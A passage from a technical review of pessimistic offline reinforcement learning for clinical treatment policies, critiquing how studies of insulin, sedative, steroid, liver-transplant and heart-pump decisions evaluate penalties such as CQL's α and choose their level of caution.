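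MOBILE (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) keeps an uncertainty estimate but uses it to penalize the value update rather than the reward. This update uses the Bellman equation, which relates a Q-value to the values of the next states. Each model in an ensemble gives its own version of the update, and MOBILE lowers the result where those versions disagree.

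Suppose five models predict different blood pressures after a dose. If all five pressures are safe and have a value of 0.90, the updates are identical and the penalty is zero, however far apart the pressures are. If two of the five fall into a range with a value of only 0.40, the updates have a standard deviation of 0.24. The penalty therefore focuses on disagreements that affect the outcome, but it offers no protection when all the models make the same mistake, like the five straight lines that missed the levelling-off of a drug's effect.

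### Insulin, sedation and steroids

To find out what pessimism contributes, researchers have to train the same network on the same records with α at zero and compare the two policies. Comparing CQL with clinicians doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. In the three-dose example, CQL at α = 0.02 helps 83% of patients, compared with 80% for the clinicians' mixture of doses and 60% for a search without the penalty, so CQL beats the clinicians because of the penalty. If the records had held 400 high-dose patients instead of 4, the search would almost certainly have found the medium dose without the penalty. CQL would still have beaten the clinicians, by 83% to about 71%, but the penalty would have added nothing.

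Three recent studies of drug dosing compared CQL with clinicians. None reports results with CQL's penalty weight α set to 0. All three used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate network on the records to predict the total reward a given policy would earn.

In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called GLUCOSE to set hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery. They trained it on 5,228 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to the AI Clinician's database, and tested it on 920 others and on 649 patients from eICU, a database that covers 208 American hospitals. The reward was highest for a blood glucose of 140 to 180 mg/dL and lowest below 70 or at 220 and above. They combined CQL with a network that predicts the full range of outcomes after each dose. The network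 captures aleatoric uncertainty, while CQL's penalty is aimed at doses that rarely appear in the records.

In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) studied dexmedetomidine, a sedative that may protect intensive-care patients from delirium (acute confusion). Their policy chose a dose every six hours. The records covered 2,531 admissions in Seoul, plus 274 in Salzburg for external testing. The reward was +1 for a stay without delirium and −1 for delirium.

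In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to choose daily steroid doses for up to seven days. They used data from 3,070 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and 372 in eICU, and set α to 0.5. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, with small additions for improvements in organ function and blood glucose.

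| Drug | Learned policy | Clinicians | Learned policy, external | Clinicians, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 0.00 | −1.29 | −0.63 | −1.02 |
| Dexmedetomidine | 0.390 | −0.051 | 0.186 | −0.436 |
| Steroids | 1.94 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.71 |

The studies use different rewards, so results can only be compared within a row. The learned policy has the best result in every row, and the 95% confidence intervals never overlap. But some of the clinicians' figures look wrong, and clinicians are the only group whose actual results were recorded.

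In the dexmedetomidine study, delirium occurred in 810 of the 2,531 Seoul admissions and was absent in the other 1,721. If each case of delirium counts once, the average reward was 0.36, or a little less after discounting. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated it at −0.051. Across five test groups, its estimate for the clinicians' dosing ranged from −0.570 to 0.436, and its estimate for random dosing (0.137) was higher than for the clinicians' dosing. Because the method can be off by a third of a point on known results, its estimates are weak evidence for an advantage of 0.44.

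Lee, Chung and colleagues also reweighted real patient courses, as Raghu and colleagues had done for sepsis. This method estimated the clinicians' value at 0.283, much closer to the recorded outcomes. It estimated the learned policy's value at −0.475, which reverses the ranking, but the interval ran from −3.197 to 1.222. The policy differed so much from clinical practice that its estimate rested on the equivalent of 3.33 admissions. In Salzburg, the reweighted estimate was higher for the policy than for the clinicians, but it rested on the equivalent of 8 admissions. Lee, Chung and colleagues concede that these effective sample sizes are too small and want further evaluation on larger data sets before any prospective study.

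A simpler problem with the steroid study is that its reported values are higher than its rewards allow. Of the MIMIC-IV patients, 38.6% died, so the rewards for survival and death average 0.23. The other rewards could add at most 0.15 a day, or 1.05 over seven days. The clinicians' average therefore can't exceed about 1.28, but the reported figure is 1.84. The eICU figure of 1.71 also exceeds its maximum of about 1.4. Either the calculation used different rewards from those in the paper, or the evaluation overestimates values by more than the 0.1 difference between the two policies.

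Another difficulty is that Zhang, Liang and colleagues excluded every patient with no record of receiving a steroid. Their policy differs from clinicians mostly by giving steroids less often. On the first day in the eICU hospitals, it gives them to 22% of patients, while clinicians gave them to 47%. Days without a steroid are common in the records, because a patient who got one on Tuesday may have had none on Monday, so CQL has plenty of support for "no steroid" on any given day. But the data contain no patient who went without steroids throughout, and a penalty calculated separately for each day can't reflect this.

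To pick an insulin policy, Desman and colleagues trained 200 models, kept the one with the best lower confidence limit on the 920 test patients, and reported its score on those same patients. That score is subject to the winner's curse, which affects the choice of a model as much as the choice of a dose. The eICU patients were not used to choose the model, and on them its advantage over clinicians shrinks from 1.29 to 0.39. Differences between hospitals may explain some of the drop, but 0.39 is the safer figure.

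### What doctors thought of the insulin doses

Desman and colleagues also had two senior endocrinologists go through 20 patients hour by hour and write down the insulin dose they would have given. The endocrinologists saw the whole record, including each patient's later glucose levels, whereas GLUCOSE had no access to later hours. For the MIMIC-IV patients, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.90 units on average, compared with 1.97 for the clinicians who had treated the patients. For the eICU patients, the figures were 1.90 and 2.24.

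Six other clinicians did the same exercise with the same hindsight. Senior intensivists came slightly closer to the endocrinologists' doses than GLUCOSE did (0.82 and 1.58 units), and junior intensivists and nurse practitioners were slightly further away, but all these differences could be due to chance. Two further intensivists then rated every set of doses without knowing its source. They judged GLUCOSE's doses similar to or better than the clinicians' in safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

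This is better evidence than the value estimates because it doesn't depend on a network's predictions. It suggests that the doses are sensible, but it can't show that the penalty made them so, because the endocrinologists never saw doses from the same network without the penalty. Desman and colleagues also capped doses at 10 units an hour and reduced the reward for large doses, and either measure alone might have prevented the most dangerous recommendations.

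A third kind of evidence is that patients spent the most time in the target range when their clinicians happened to give about the dose GLUCOSE would have given. This is weaker support for the policy than it seems, because patients whose glucose is steady tend to stay in range anyway, and they need so little insulin that the policy and the clinicians will easily agree on the dose.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues rely on a similar comparison in their ventilation study. As anaesthesia wears off, clinicians have to decide from moment to moment whether to keep ventilating the patient. The study used CQL to learn a policy from 14,306 operations in Seoul, tested it externally on 406 from a second hospital, and again compared it only with clinicians. Under fitted Q-evaluation, the best of 300 models had a lower confidence limit of 0.185, against an upper limit of −0.406 for clinicians. The longer the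 clinicians' ventilation differed from the policy's, the longer the patient's oxygen, heart rate or blood pressure tended to be out of bounds (a rank correlation of 0.25). But both quantities are durations, and a patient who takes fifteen minutes to wake has more time for disagreement and instability than one who takes three, whatever the ventilator does.

Simulated patients could supply the missing comparison, because a program can give the same patient the doses chosen with and without the penalty and compare the results. Desman and colleagues note that most earlier work on insulin dosing took place in simulators, and they count its lack of human evaluation as a weakness. A simulator would be more informative for testing only what α does, though, as long as the training records were as lopsided as real ones.

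### Matching livers to patients

*Liver transplant donor-recipient matching with offline reinforcement learning* (Melehy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the missing comparison on a clinical problem, using CQL. It used American transplant registry data on 43,595 candidates who were on the waiting list between 2017 and 2022. Each new MELD score, which measures how sick a liver patient is, starts a new step. The possible actions at each step are to transplant the available liver, keep the patient waiting, or take the patient off the list.

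They tried α at 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and chose 0.1. At lower values, they saw signs of overestimation, in which the training loss levels off while the Q-values keep rising. At higher values, the network fitted the records poorly. So the penalty did restrain the Q-values. But the article only reports results for the policy at α = 0.1, so they don't show whether the policy at α = 0 would have matched patients any worse. That policy might not have done badly, because the network already used double Q-learning, a separate safeguard in which one network picks the treatment and another estimates its value.

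Melehy and colleagues preferred clinical measures to value estimates. The table compares the policy with two rules for transplanting whenever MELD passes a threshold and with a conventional model that predicts graft failure. The test set contained 5,334 real transplants.

| Rule | Transplants | Failed matches avoided | Successes kept | Waiting-list deaths given a liver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 6,927 | 73% | 93% | 47% |
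| Graft-failure model (boosted trees) | 8,916 | 72% | 78% | 59% |
| MELD above 15 | 33,247 | 7% | 95% | 91% |
| MELD above 30 | 8,653 | 62% | 49% | 41% |

CQL has the best balance of the four. It avoids as many failed matches as the graft-failure model and keeps more of the successful ones. The comparison with the boosted trees is fairly informative because both methods learned from the same patients, but they differ in far more than a penalty, since CQL looks ahead over the whole waiting period while the trees evaluate a single match.

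In these percentages, a success counts as "kept" if the patient receives the liver that worked or any earlier one, although nobody knows how the earlier one would have done. The same liver can also go to several patients. When Melehy and colleagues allowed each liver to be used only once, the policy still found one for 85% of the patients who had died or become too ill while waiting, but they acknowledge that the supply of donors in this test was far less restricted than in reality.

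Another problem is that the registry shows which liver a patient received but not which ones the transplant team turned down. Melehy and colleagues therefore assigned each waiting patient, at each new MELD score, one donor at random from an average of eight suitable ones, and treated the wait as a decision to refuse that liver. About 12% of the test steps are transplants, and nearly all the rest are these reconstructed refusals. CQL's penalty depends on these shares. If hospitals had measured MELD twice as often, the data would contain more refusals and a smaller share of transplants, so the same α would penalize transplanting more, even though the patients and livers were the same.

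The reward may also make the 73% look better than it should. The policy earned a bonus for refusing a liver that later failed in another patient. Several patients could be matched with the same donor, so a liver that failed in a test patient may have appeared in the training data with a bonus for refusing it. Melehy and colleagues say the system is not intended for use in its current form.

### The same method with and without a penalty

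Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, makes the comparison that the other clinical studies lack. Wanjari starts with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates a state's value from the better results among the recorded treatments and never evaluates a treatment that is missing from the records. Wanjari's version, Geo-IQL, adds a penalty to the reward and changes nothing else.

The penalty uses distance. For each recorded step, the program calculates the average distance d to the ten nearest steps in the data, counting both the patient's state and the treatment. The 30% of steps with the closest neighbours get no penalty. For the others, the program converts d into a score U, which is the excess over that 30% threshold divided by a typical spread, and subtracts

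λ × (2 − 1.5/(1 + U)) × U

from the reward. A step with U = 1 loses 1.25λ and a step with U = 3 loses about 4.9λ, so the penalty grows slightly faster than the distance. The program can calculate all the penalties before training starts, which makes the method much cheaper than CQL or an ensemble.

Wanjari also offers a proof that the penalised value is a lower bound. The proof assumes that the true and learned Q-values each have a maximum rate of change as the patient or the dose changes, and that λ is larger than the sum of the two rates. Nobody knows the true rate for patients, and a drug that turns toxic above a certain dose could make it very high. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the penalty in use, because the proof subtracts the distance to the single nearest record from the Q-value, whereas the algorithm subtracts a rescaled average of ten distances from the reward.

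The penalty made a clear difference in one of three simulated robot tasks. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over five training runs.

| Robot | IQL | IQL with penalty | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 80.1 ± 21.8 | 98.9 ± 5.3 | 82.6 ± 21.1 |
| Walker2d | 80.2 ± 17.9 | 82.1 ± 13.4 | 78.3 ± 18.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 42.5 ± 3.0 | 45.4 ± 0.8 |

The gain on Hopper is about 1.9 standard errors, so it is suggestive on its own. The smaller variation between training runs is at least as interesting, because a hospital would train a policy once and have to use the result.

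For sepsis, Wanjari used MIMIC-III and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor:

| Measure | IQL | IQL with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement with clinicians, last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Q-value of the policy's choice minus that of the clinicians' | −0.017 | +0.014 |
| Deviation from clinicians' vasopressor dose | 0.496 | 0.572 |
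| Deviation from clinicians' fluid dose | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Wanjari takes this to mean that plain IQL only imitates clinicians and doesn't improve patient outcomes, while the penalty lets the policy safely improve on what clinicians do. But none of these measures is a patient outcome, and there is no off-policy evaluation. The third row is calculated from each method's own Q-values, which include the penalties in the penalised version, so the two figures aren't on the same scale. A policy that picks treatments for their high Q-values should score above zero in that row anyway.

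The rise in agreement over the last few steps is the most striking result, but it is hard to interpret. Wanjari argues that clinicians' final decisions matter most because they either prepare a patient for discharge or respond to a crisis. But the measure includes patients who died, and matching their last treatments is not evidence of a good policy. The penalty also moved the policy slightly further from clinicians' doses overall, which is odd because it is meant to keep the policy close to the data.

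## How much caution is right?

Every pessimistic method has a setting that controls how cautious it is, such as λ in an uncertainty penalty or α in CQL. In the three-dose example, changing λ alone can change which dose is chosen. If u is one over the square root of the number of patients at each dose, the scores are 0.80 − 0.05λ for the low dose, 0.84 − 0.10λ for the medium dose and 1.00 − 0.50λ for the high dose. The high dose scores highest when λ is below 0.4, the medium dose when λ is between 0.4 and 0.8, and the low dose when λ is above 0.8.

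| λ | Dose chosen | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | High | 0.60 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Medium | 0.83 |
| Above 0.8 | Low | 0.80 |

A planner with too little caution chooses the high dose because four out of four patients happened to do well on it, while one with too much recommends the most common treatment. Too little caution is the worse mistake here, losing 23 percentage points against 3. Whether a high λ is safer in general depends on the true chances of success, which nobody knows. If the high dose really worked 95% of the time, a λ below 0.4 would be right and a higher one would lose 12 or 15 points. The records would look the same in that case, and four successes out of four would be even more likely.

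The right λ, like CQL's α, depends on the units of the reward. With the AI Clinician's rewards of ±100, the medium dose scores highest for λ between 80 and 160.

### Why benchmark settings don't transfer

The effect of a given λ depends on the method's other settings. MOPO's penalty is the largest deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, so adding networks tends to raise it even if the data stay the same. (The largest of 5 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 20 is 1.9 above.) Lu and colleagues found that longer rollouts combined with larger penalties usually improved results on simulated robots, contrary to the common advice to keep rollouts short. Their automatic search over the penalty, rollout length and number of models together found settings that were very different from the hand-tuned ones and performed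 much better.

Some methods set their thresholds relative to the records. Tumay and colleagues, for example, set their density threshold so that 1% of validation records fall below it. This removes the problem of units, but someone still has to choose the percentage. *UNIQ* (2026) adapts its caution to each state, but it also has a global penalty, which its developers set by hand to 0 for two benchmark data sets and 0.5 for the other seven.

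Researchers can find such values on a benchmark by running the policy in the simulator and checking its score. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) point out that many studies do this extensively without documenting it, although offline learning is supposed to work without any trials. They propose counting the trials. Their protocol trains policies with randomly drawn settings, then simulates a tuner that must pick one of eight policies after a limited number of noisy trials.

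Each test run of a treatment policy would mean treating one patient. Distinguishing a policy that saves 83% of patients from one that saves 80% takes about 2,600 patients per policy by the usual trial standards (5% significance and 80% power). Comparing eight values of λ this way would take about 21,000 patients, more than were in the AI Clinician's records.

*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) describes testing hyperparameters in a learned dynamics model, for programs that will go on learning after deployment. Using this approach to choose λ is circular if the same model trained the policy. The policy with the highest value in a model is, by definition, the one that a thorough search finds with no penalty, so λ = 0 would always score best. This case requires an independent test, and the most obvious one is to evaluate the policies on records that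 the training didn't use.

### Choosing a policy from held-out records

*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) is the standard reference on this question in healthcare. Tang and Wiens tested whether off-policy estimates can be used to pick good policies from a list of candidates. They used a sepsis simulator, which let them calculate every policy's true value. The simulator has 1,440 patient states and eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. They generated 10,000 patient courses for training and another 10,000 for validation, all with random treatment. They trained 96 candidate policies by varying the network size, learning rate and length of training, and repeated the experiment ten times.

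| Score used to rank the policies | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Reweighted patient courses | 0.74 |
| Rollouts in a learned dynamics model | 0.66 |
| Reweighting combined with fitted Q-evaluation | 0.64 |
| The policy's own Q-values, or their training error | below 0.3 |

Fitted Q-evaluation ranked the candidate policies most accurately, but it was also the slowest method because it trains a new series of networks for each candidate. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using reweighting to cut the list to about 24, then fitted Q-evaluation to choose among those. This worked as well as applying fitted Q-evaluation to all 96, except with very small validation sets, such as those with 500 courses. The policy ranked first by the combined estimate was sometimes poor, but the top five nearly always included one close to the best, whichever estimate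 they used.

The last row is a warning for clinical studies. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which combines CQL with MOPO, describes a search over 34,992 combinations of settings, although the options it lists give only 5,832. It treats a low temporal-difference error, the gap between a Q-value and its training target, as the goal of training. But a low error shows only that the Q-values are consistent with one another, which can be true even when they are wrong.

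Tang and Wiens acknowledge two limits on how far the good results apply to choosing λ. Treatments in their data were chosen at random, so the data covered every state and treatment well, which data from clinicians' decisions don't. Also, none of the candidate policies used pessimism. Tang and Wiens expect the approach to work for pessimistic methods if the evaluation also allows for poor coverage, for example by ruling out rare treatments.

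The three-dose example shows why that condition matters. Suppose the held-out records contain two patients on the high dose. Both will become stable 36% of the time (0.6²), which makes the estimate for the high dose 1.00 and leads to the selection of a λ below 0.4. The held-out records reveal the error the other 64% of the time, so they help, but they are sparse in the same places as the training records.

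Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III to learn treatment policies. Their method rules out any treatment whose estimated probability under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold, and they tried eight thresholds. Estimated survival was close to 100% for policies whose estimates rested on very few patients, and it fell as the effective sample size rose.

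Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size and chose the policy with the highest estimated value among those that met it. For four-hour steps, the minimum was 145 for the first version of their method and 60 for the second. They acknowledge that they set these cutoffs by hand and that this could bias the results. Raising the cutoff, like raising the penalty weight λ, favours policies closer to usual care. The first version's four-hour policy had an estimated survival of 94.9% (95% confidence interval 92.5% to 96.7%), compared with 94.1% for clinicians, so it is unclear whether the policy was any better than usual care.

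### Staying close to clinicians, and asking them

A limit on departures from usual care doesn't require an estimate of value. One such limit excludes treatments that clinicians gave less often than a set threshold. In the three-dose example, any threshold between 0.8% and 20% works well because it excludes the high dose and keeps the medium one. A threshold above 20% leaves only the low dose. Like CQL's penalty, this limit depends on the share of patients who received a dose, not the number of patients.

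The chemotherapy study blends the two policies instead, giving 40% weight to the behaviour policy and 60% to the learned one. Such a blend would raise the share of patients who become stable from 60% to 68% if the three-dose planner wrongly chose the high dose, and lower it from 83% to 82% if the planner rightly chose the medium dose. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, but 68% is still much worse than usual care.

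Clinicians can also review the recommendations. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, reports that researchers often add plausibility checks to their off-policy estimates, such as whether patients with low Q-values die more often, but that evaluation still varies between studies. Clinicians' review would be most useful for choosing λ if they saw the patients whose recommended treatment changes with λ, without knowing which value produced which treatment. They would probably reject the high dose for a patient who obviously shouldn't have it. They may also reject good treatments for being unfamiliar, which pushes the choice towards a larger λ.

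Researchers have more recently tried to do without a separate evaluator. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) object that off-policy estimators also have settings, which researchers usually tune in the true environment. In the sepsis simulator, however, Tang and Wiens found that the usual rules of thumb were close to optimal. Fellows and colleagues train an ensemble to represent many plausible versions of the dynamics, and choose the planner's settings by the median return across these versions. On simulated robots, their value estimates had less than a quarter of the average error of fitted Q-evaluation.

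However, using the median doesn't protect against choosing a dose that looks best by luck. If we treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before seeing the records, the median estimate afterwards is 0.87 for the high dose and 0.84 for the medium dose. The spread of plausible values is much wider for the high dose. Fellows and colleagues use this spread as a sign of unreliability, but someone would still have to decide how much spread to accept.

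There is little experience with choosing the level of caution when samples are small. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems, finds limited work on using past records to choose the learning algorithm for a deployed system when data are scarce.

### Does a penalty belong in the reward?

Some researchers accept pessimism but object to the form it takes in MOPO and MOReL. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022) argue in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* that uncertainty about the next state is a different kind of quantity from reward, so subtracting it from reward can distort the trade-off between outcome and risk. A treatment needs no penalty if all the next states possible under the model lead to similar outcomes, which is also the idea behind MOBILE.

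The distortion can be serious when a course of treatment lasts many steps. Suppose survival is worth 1 and death 0, and every step carries a penalty of 0.03, the same as the well-recorded low dose at λ = 0.6. A plan that gives a very sick patient a 30% chance of surviving a 14-step stay scores 0.30 − 0.42 = −0.12. A plan under which the patient dies in the first step scores −0.03, so the planner chooses it. Setting negative values to zero, as VI-LCB does, would only make the two plans tie.

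Guo and colleagues leave the reward alone and make the dynamics pessimistic. They start with a belief, a probability distribution over possible versions of the dynamics. At each simulated step, the program draws N versions from this belief, ranks them by the value the patient could expect under each, and uses the k-th worst. The update is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × average of [k-th lowest of N expected next values]

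With N = k = 1, this is an ordinary average over the belief. Guo and colleagues prove that the values fall as N grows and rise as k grows. This is equivalent to planning with a reweighted belief that concentrates around the version ranked (k − 1)/(N − 1) of the way up from the bottom. In the example of the very sick patient, no plan can score below zero, because each score is still an average of possible outcomes.

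Applied to the three doses, with k = 1 and all success rates equally plausible at the start, the method gives approximately these values:

| N | Low | Medium | High | Dose chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | Medium or high (exact tie) |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | Medium |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.65 | Medium |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 | Low |

N sets the level of caution, as λ does, and too large an N also leads back to the most common treatment. But N doesn't depend on the units of the reward, which may be why one setting can work for several problems. Guo and colleagues report that their method clearly beat the previous best on 9 of 18 benchmark data sets without separate tuning for each. However, the belief has to be wide wherever the records are sparse, and an ensemble doesn't guarantee this.

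### The case for no penalty at all

Ni and colleagues question pessimism itself. A pessimistic planner looks for the policy that does best under the worst plausible version of the dynamics, or something close to it. They prefer a Bayesian planner, which looks for the policy with the best average over all plausible versions:

- pessimistic: choose π to maximise the minimum over m of J(π, m)
- Bayesian: choose π to maximise the average over m of J(π, m)

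Here m is a version of the dynamics, and J(π, m) is the value of policy π under it. The Bayesian policy also accounts for everything that has happened since deployment, so it can try an unfamiliar option and drop it if the results are bad.

They illustrate this with their two-option example, in which nobody had picked the second option. The planner makes 100 successive choices, and the first option succeeds half the time. With a large enough penalty, the planner always picks the first option, even if the second is far better. The Bayesian planner tests the second option briefly and then settles on the better one. Suppose it makes ten tests. If the second option succeeds 80% of the time, it achieves about 80 successes, instead of the 50 expected from always picking the first. If the second option succeeds only 20% of the time, it achieves about 47.

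Longer problems are harder because, without a penalty, nothing holds down overestimated Q-values. Ni and colleagues address this with very long rollouts, often of 64 to 512 steps. The Q-value estimated at the end of an H-step rollout has weight γ^H, which for γ = 0.99 is 95% after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. The program ends a rollout early if the disagreement among its 100 models exceeds the highest level found in the records. Although the method has no penalty, it is sensitive to this threshold. When the researchers lowered it to the 99th percentile, the average score on their main robot benchmark fell from 80.1 to 45.1.

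They tested it on 33 data sets from simulated robots, against methods that mostly use some form of pessimism:

| Kind of records | Data sets | Among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

It had the highest average score on 7 data sets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin. Its large gains included those on records from a walking robot that moved at random (34.1 against 27.9) and from a robot hand that imitated people handling a pen (91.3 against 74.1). But the best pessimistic method had a higher overall average on each of the four benchmarks, including the main one (83.6 against 80.1) and a set of mazes (64.9 against 28.8).

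Ni and colleagues also added a penalty to their own method, dividing u by its average in the records so that λ would mean roughly the same thing everywhere. The table gives average scores that exclude the hand and maze tasks on which the method scored close to zero.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving robots (D4RL) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Moving robots (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
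| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Large penalties clearly hurt performance. But the comparison favours λ = 0, because the researchers tuned the other settings without a penalty and then kept them fixed, although Lu and colleagues had shown that the best value of each setting depends on the others. They also did this tuning in the true environment, as they acknowledge. The averages obscure some large improvements. A well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper records from a half-trained policy, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on records of people handling the pen, though the two data sets needed different values of λ.

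### Does the defence of penalties hold for small cohorts?

As Steier acknowledges, pessimism can lead to good treatments being overlooked because they are poorly recorded. The argument for pessimism is that a patient, unlike a robot, can't start again after a failure, so a reliable minimum outcome matters more than a good average. Ni and colleagues partly agree and suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

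Their Bayesian alternative also depends on trying things out, which is hard in a hospital. An average sepsis stay in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 steps, and the outcome that matters came only at the end, so a policy could learn little from one patient in time to help that patient. Learning from one patient to the next would be an experiment on people. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that optimistic policies adapted better to new robot tasks, while pessimistic ones could do better when the task resembled the recorded data. But each policy had 100,000 further steps to learn from, about as many as in 7,000 sepsis stays.

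Without that further learning, the Bayesian planner has to rely on its prior, the probabilities it started with. In the table of doses above, the N = 1 row shows the Bayesian average, and the best and worst doses tie exactly. A prior under which rarely used doses are expected to be worse would break the tie correctly. Clinicians often have good reasons for such a prior, but choosing its strength is as much a judgement as choosing λ.

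The defence of penalties also depends on three conditions. The first is that usual care is good, because a cautious policy falls back on it. This is probably true of most routine treatment, and less true for patients who usually die whatever clinicians do. The second is that u covers the model's errors, which nobody can guarantee for rare treatments at clinical sample sizes. The third is that the records contain enough data to choose a suitable λ. In Sun and Tang's test set, the estimate for the policy described above rested on the equivalent of about 6% of the patients. In a cohort of 500 with 15% held out, the same share would be four or five patients, and an estimated survival rate of 80% would have a typical error of about 19 percentage points. That error is too large to choose between values of λ whose policies differ by 3 points in survival.

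For a small cohort, then, the case for a penalty rests on the quality of usual care, not on the lower-bound theorem. It would be sensible to fix λ before looking at the estimates and to publish the recommended treatment for a range of values around it. If the recommendation stays the same across the range, the exact choice of λ matters little. If it switches between three doses as λ goes from 0.3 to 0.9, as in the example, the records aren't enough to determine which dose to recommend, but a clinical trial of the rare dose could help settle this, particularly for patients who do badly on the usual ones.

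## Have penalised dynamics models worked on clinical problems?

In cardiogenic shock, a failing heart can't supply the organs with enough blood. Doctors can place a small pump in the heart to draw blood from the left ventricle and push it into the aorta. As the patient recovers, clinicians wean them off the pump by turning it down in steps before removing it. The manufacturer suggests turning the pump down two levels at a time and checking the patient after each step, but clinicians decide when to turn it down, and practice varies widely between teams.

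In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a weaning policy from the records of 379 patients, which averaged 65.5 hours. Each state covers one hour and holds 12 measurements, such as blood pressure and heart rate, taken every ten minutes. The treatment is the pump level for the next hour, from P2 to P9. The records have the least data on unstable patients at low pump levels, the situation that a policy that weans too early would lead to.

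### A density penalty for heart pumps

Their method, CORMPO, starts from MBPO, the planner without a penalty on which MOPO is also based. CORMPO changes the reward as follows:

r̃ = physiological reward − λ₁ × large level changes + λ₂ × weaning score − λu(s,a)

The physiological reward depends on blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility (how strongly the pressure rises and falls with each beat), but not on survival or successful removal of the pump. The next two terms are clinical additions. One discourages changing the pump level by more than two, and the other rewards lowering it while the patient is stable.

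The last term is the uncertainty penalty, with u(s,a) = τ − log p(s,a), where p is a kernel density estimate and τ is a threshold. In the run on real patients, 35% of the validation records had a log density below τ. When a state-action pair has a log density above τ, u is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. The method therefore favours the most common treatments, even over others that are also well recorded.

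Tumay and colleagues evaluated the policies in a "digital twin", a separate neural network trained on the same patients' records. They simulated 1,000 six-hour courses for each policy and averaged the results over five training runs. The clinicians' row shows the twin's predictions under the pump levels that clinicians chose. SVR, a method without a dynamics model, lowers the value it assigns to treatments outside the data.

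| Policy | Physiological reward | Large level changes | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 0.175 ± 0.118 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| MBPO (no penalty) | 0.420 ± 0.139 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| MOPO | 0.373 ± 0.129 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| SVR | 0.530 ± 0.152 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 ± 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

CORMPO has the highest reward and the fewest large changes, but its lead over the clinicians is small in practical terms. The hourly reward is measured in standard deviations and limited to between −2 and 2. The averages appear to be six-hour totals, because the worst course the paper illustrates scored −12.0, which is six hours at the lower limit. If so, CORMPO's lead of 0.13 is about 0.02 standard deviations per hour.

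The weaning scores are harder to interpret. The policy that imitates clinicians weaned the most but had by far the lowest reward, well below the clinicians' own. The score also counts patients as stable when their measurements are hardly changing, even if their blood pressure is steady at a dangerous 45 mmHg. For the run on real patients, Tumay and colleagues set λ₂ to zero, so nothing in CORMPO's training reward favoured weaning.

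The twin is least reliable when the pump level changes, and those are the decisions that matter most. Its average error was 7.47 when the level changed and 4.90 when it stayed the same (averaged over the measurements, each in its own units). It also tended to predict higher rewards than real patients had under the same pump levels, by up to 60%. The clinicians' row has the same bias, so the bias cancels at least partly in a comparison, but it may not cancel for a policy that chooses different levels.

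Tumay and colleagues tuned CORMPO's λ, λ₁ and λ₂ in the same twin they used to report its results. Among the versions that beat the other methods on level changes and weaning, they kept the one with the highest reward. This gave CORMPO a further advantage, and its lead on those two measures is partly a result of how they selected it.

### Did MOPO mistake noise for ignorance?

MOPO's penalty didn't help with these patients, and its average reward was slightly lower than with no penalty. Tumay and colleagues blame a known weakness of MOPO's u, which rises with the variation in outcomes even where records are plentiful. Patients on a heart pump often have surgery or receive drugs that the pump's data don't show, so the same recorded state and pump level can lead to very different results. MOPO would then penalise common treatments because their outcomes vary, whereas a density penalty depends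 only on how common the treatments are.

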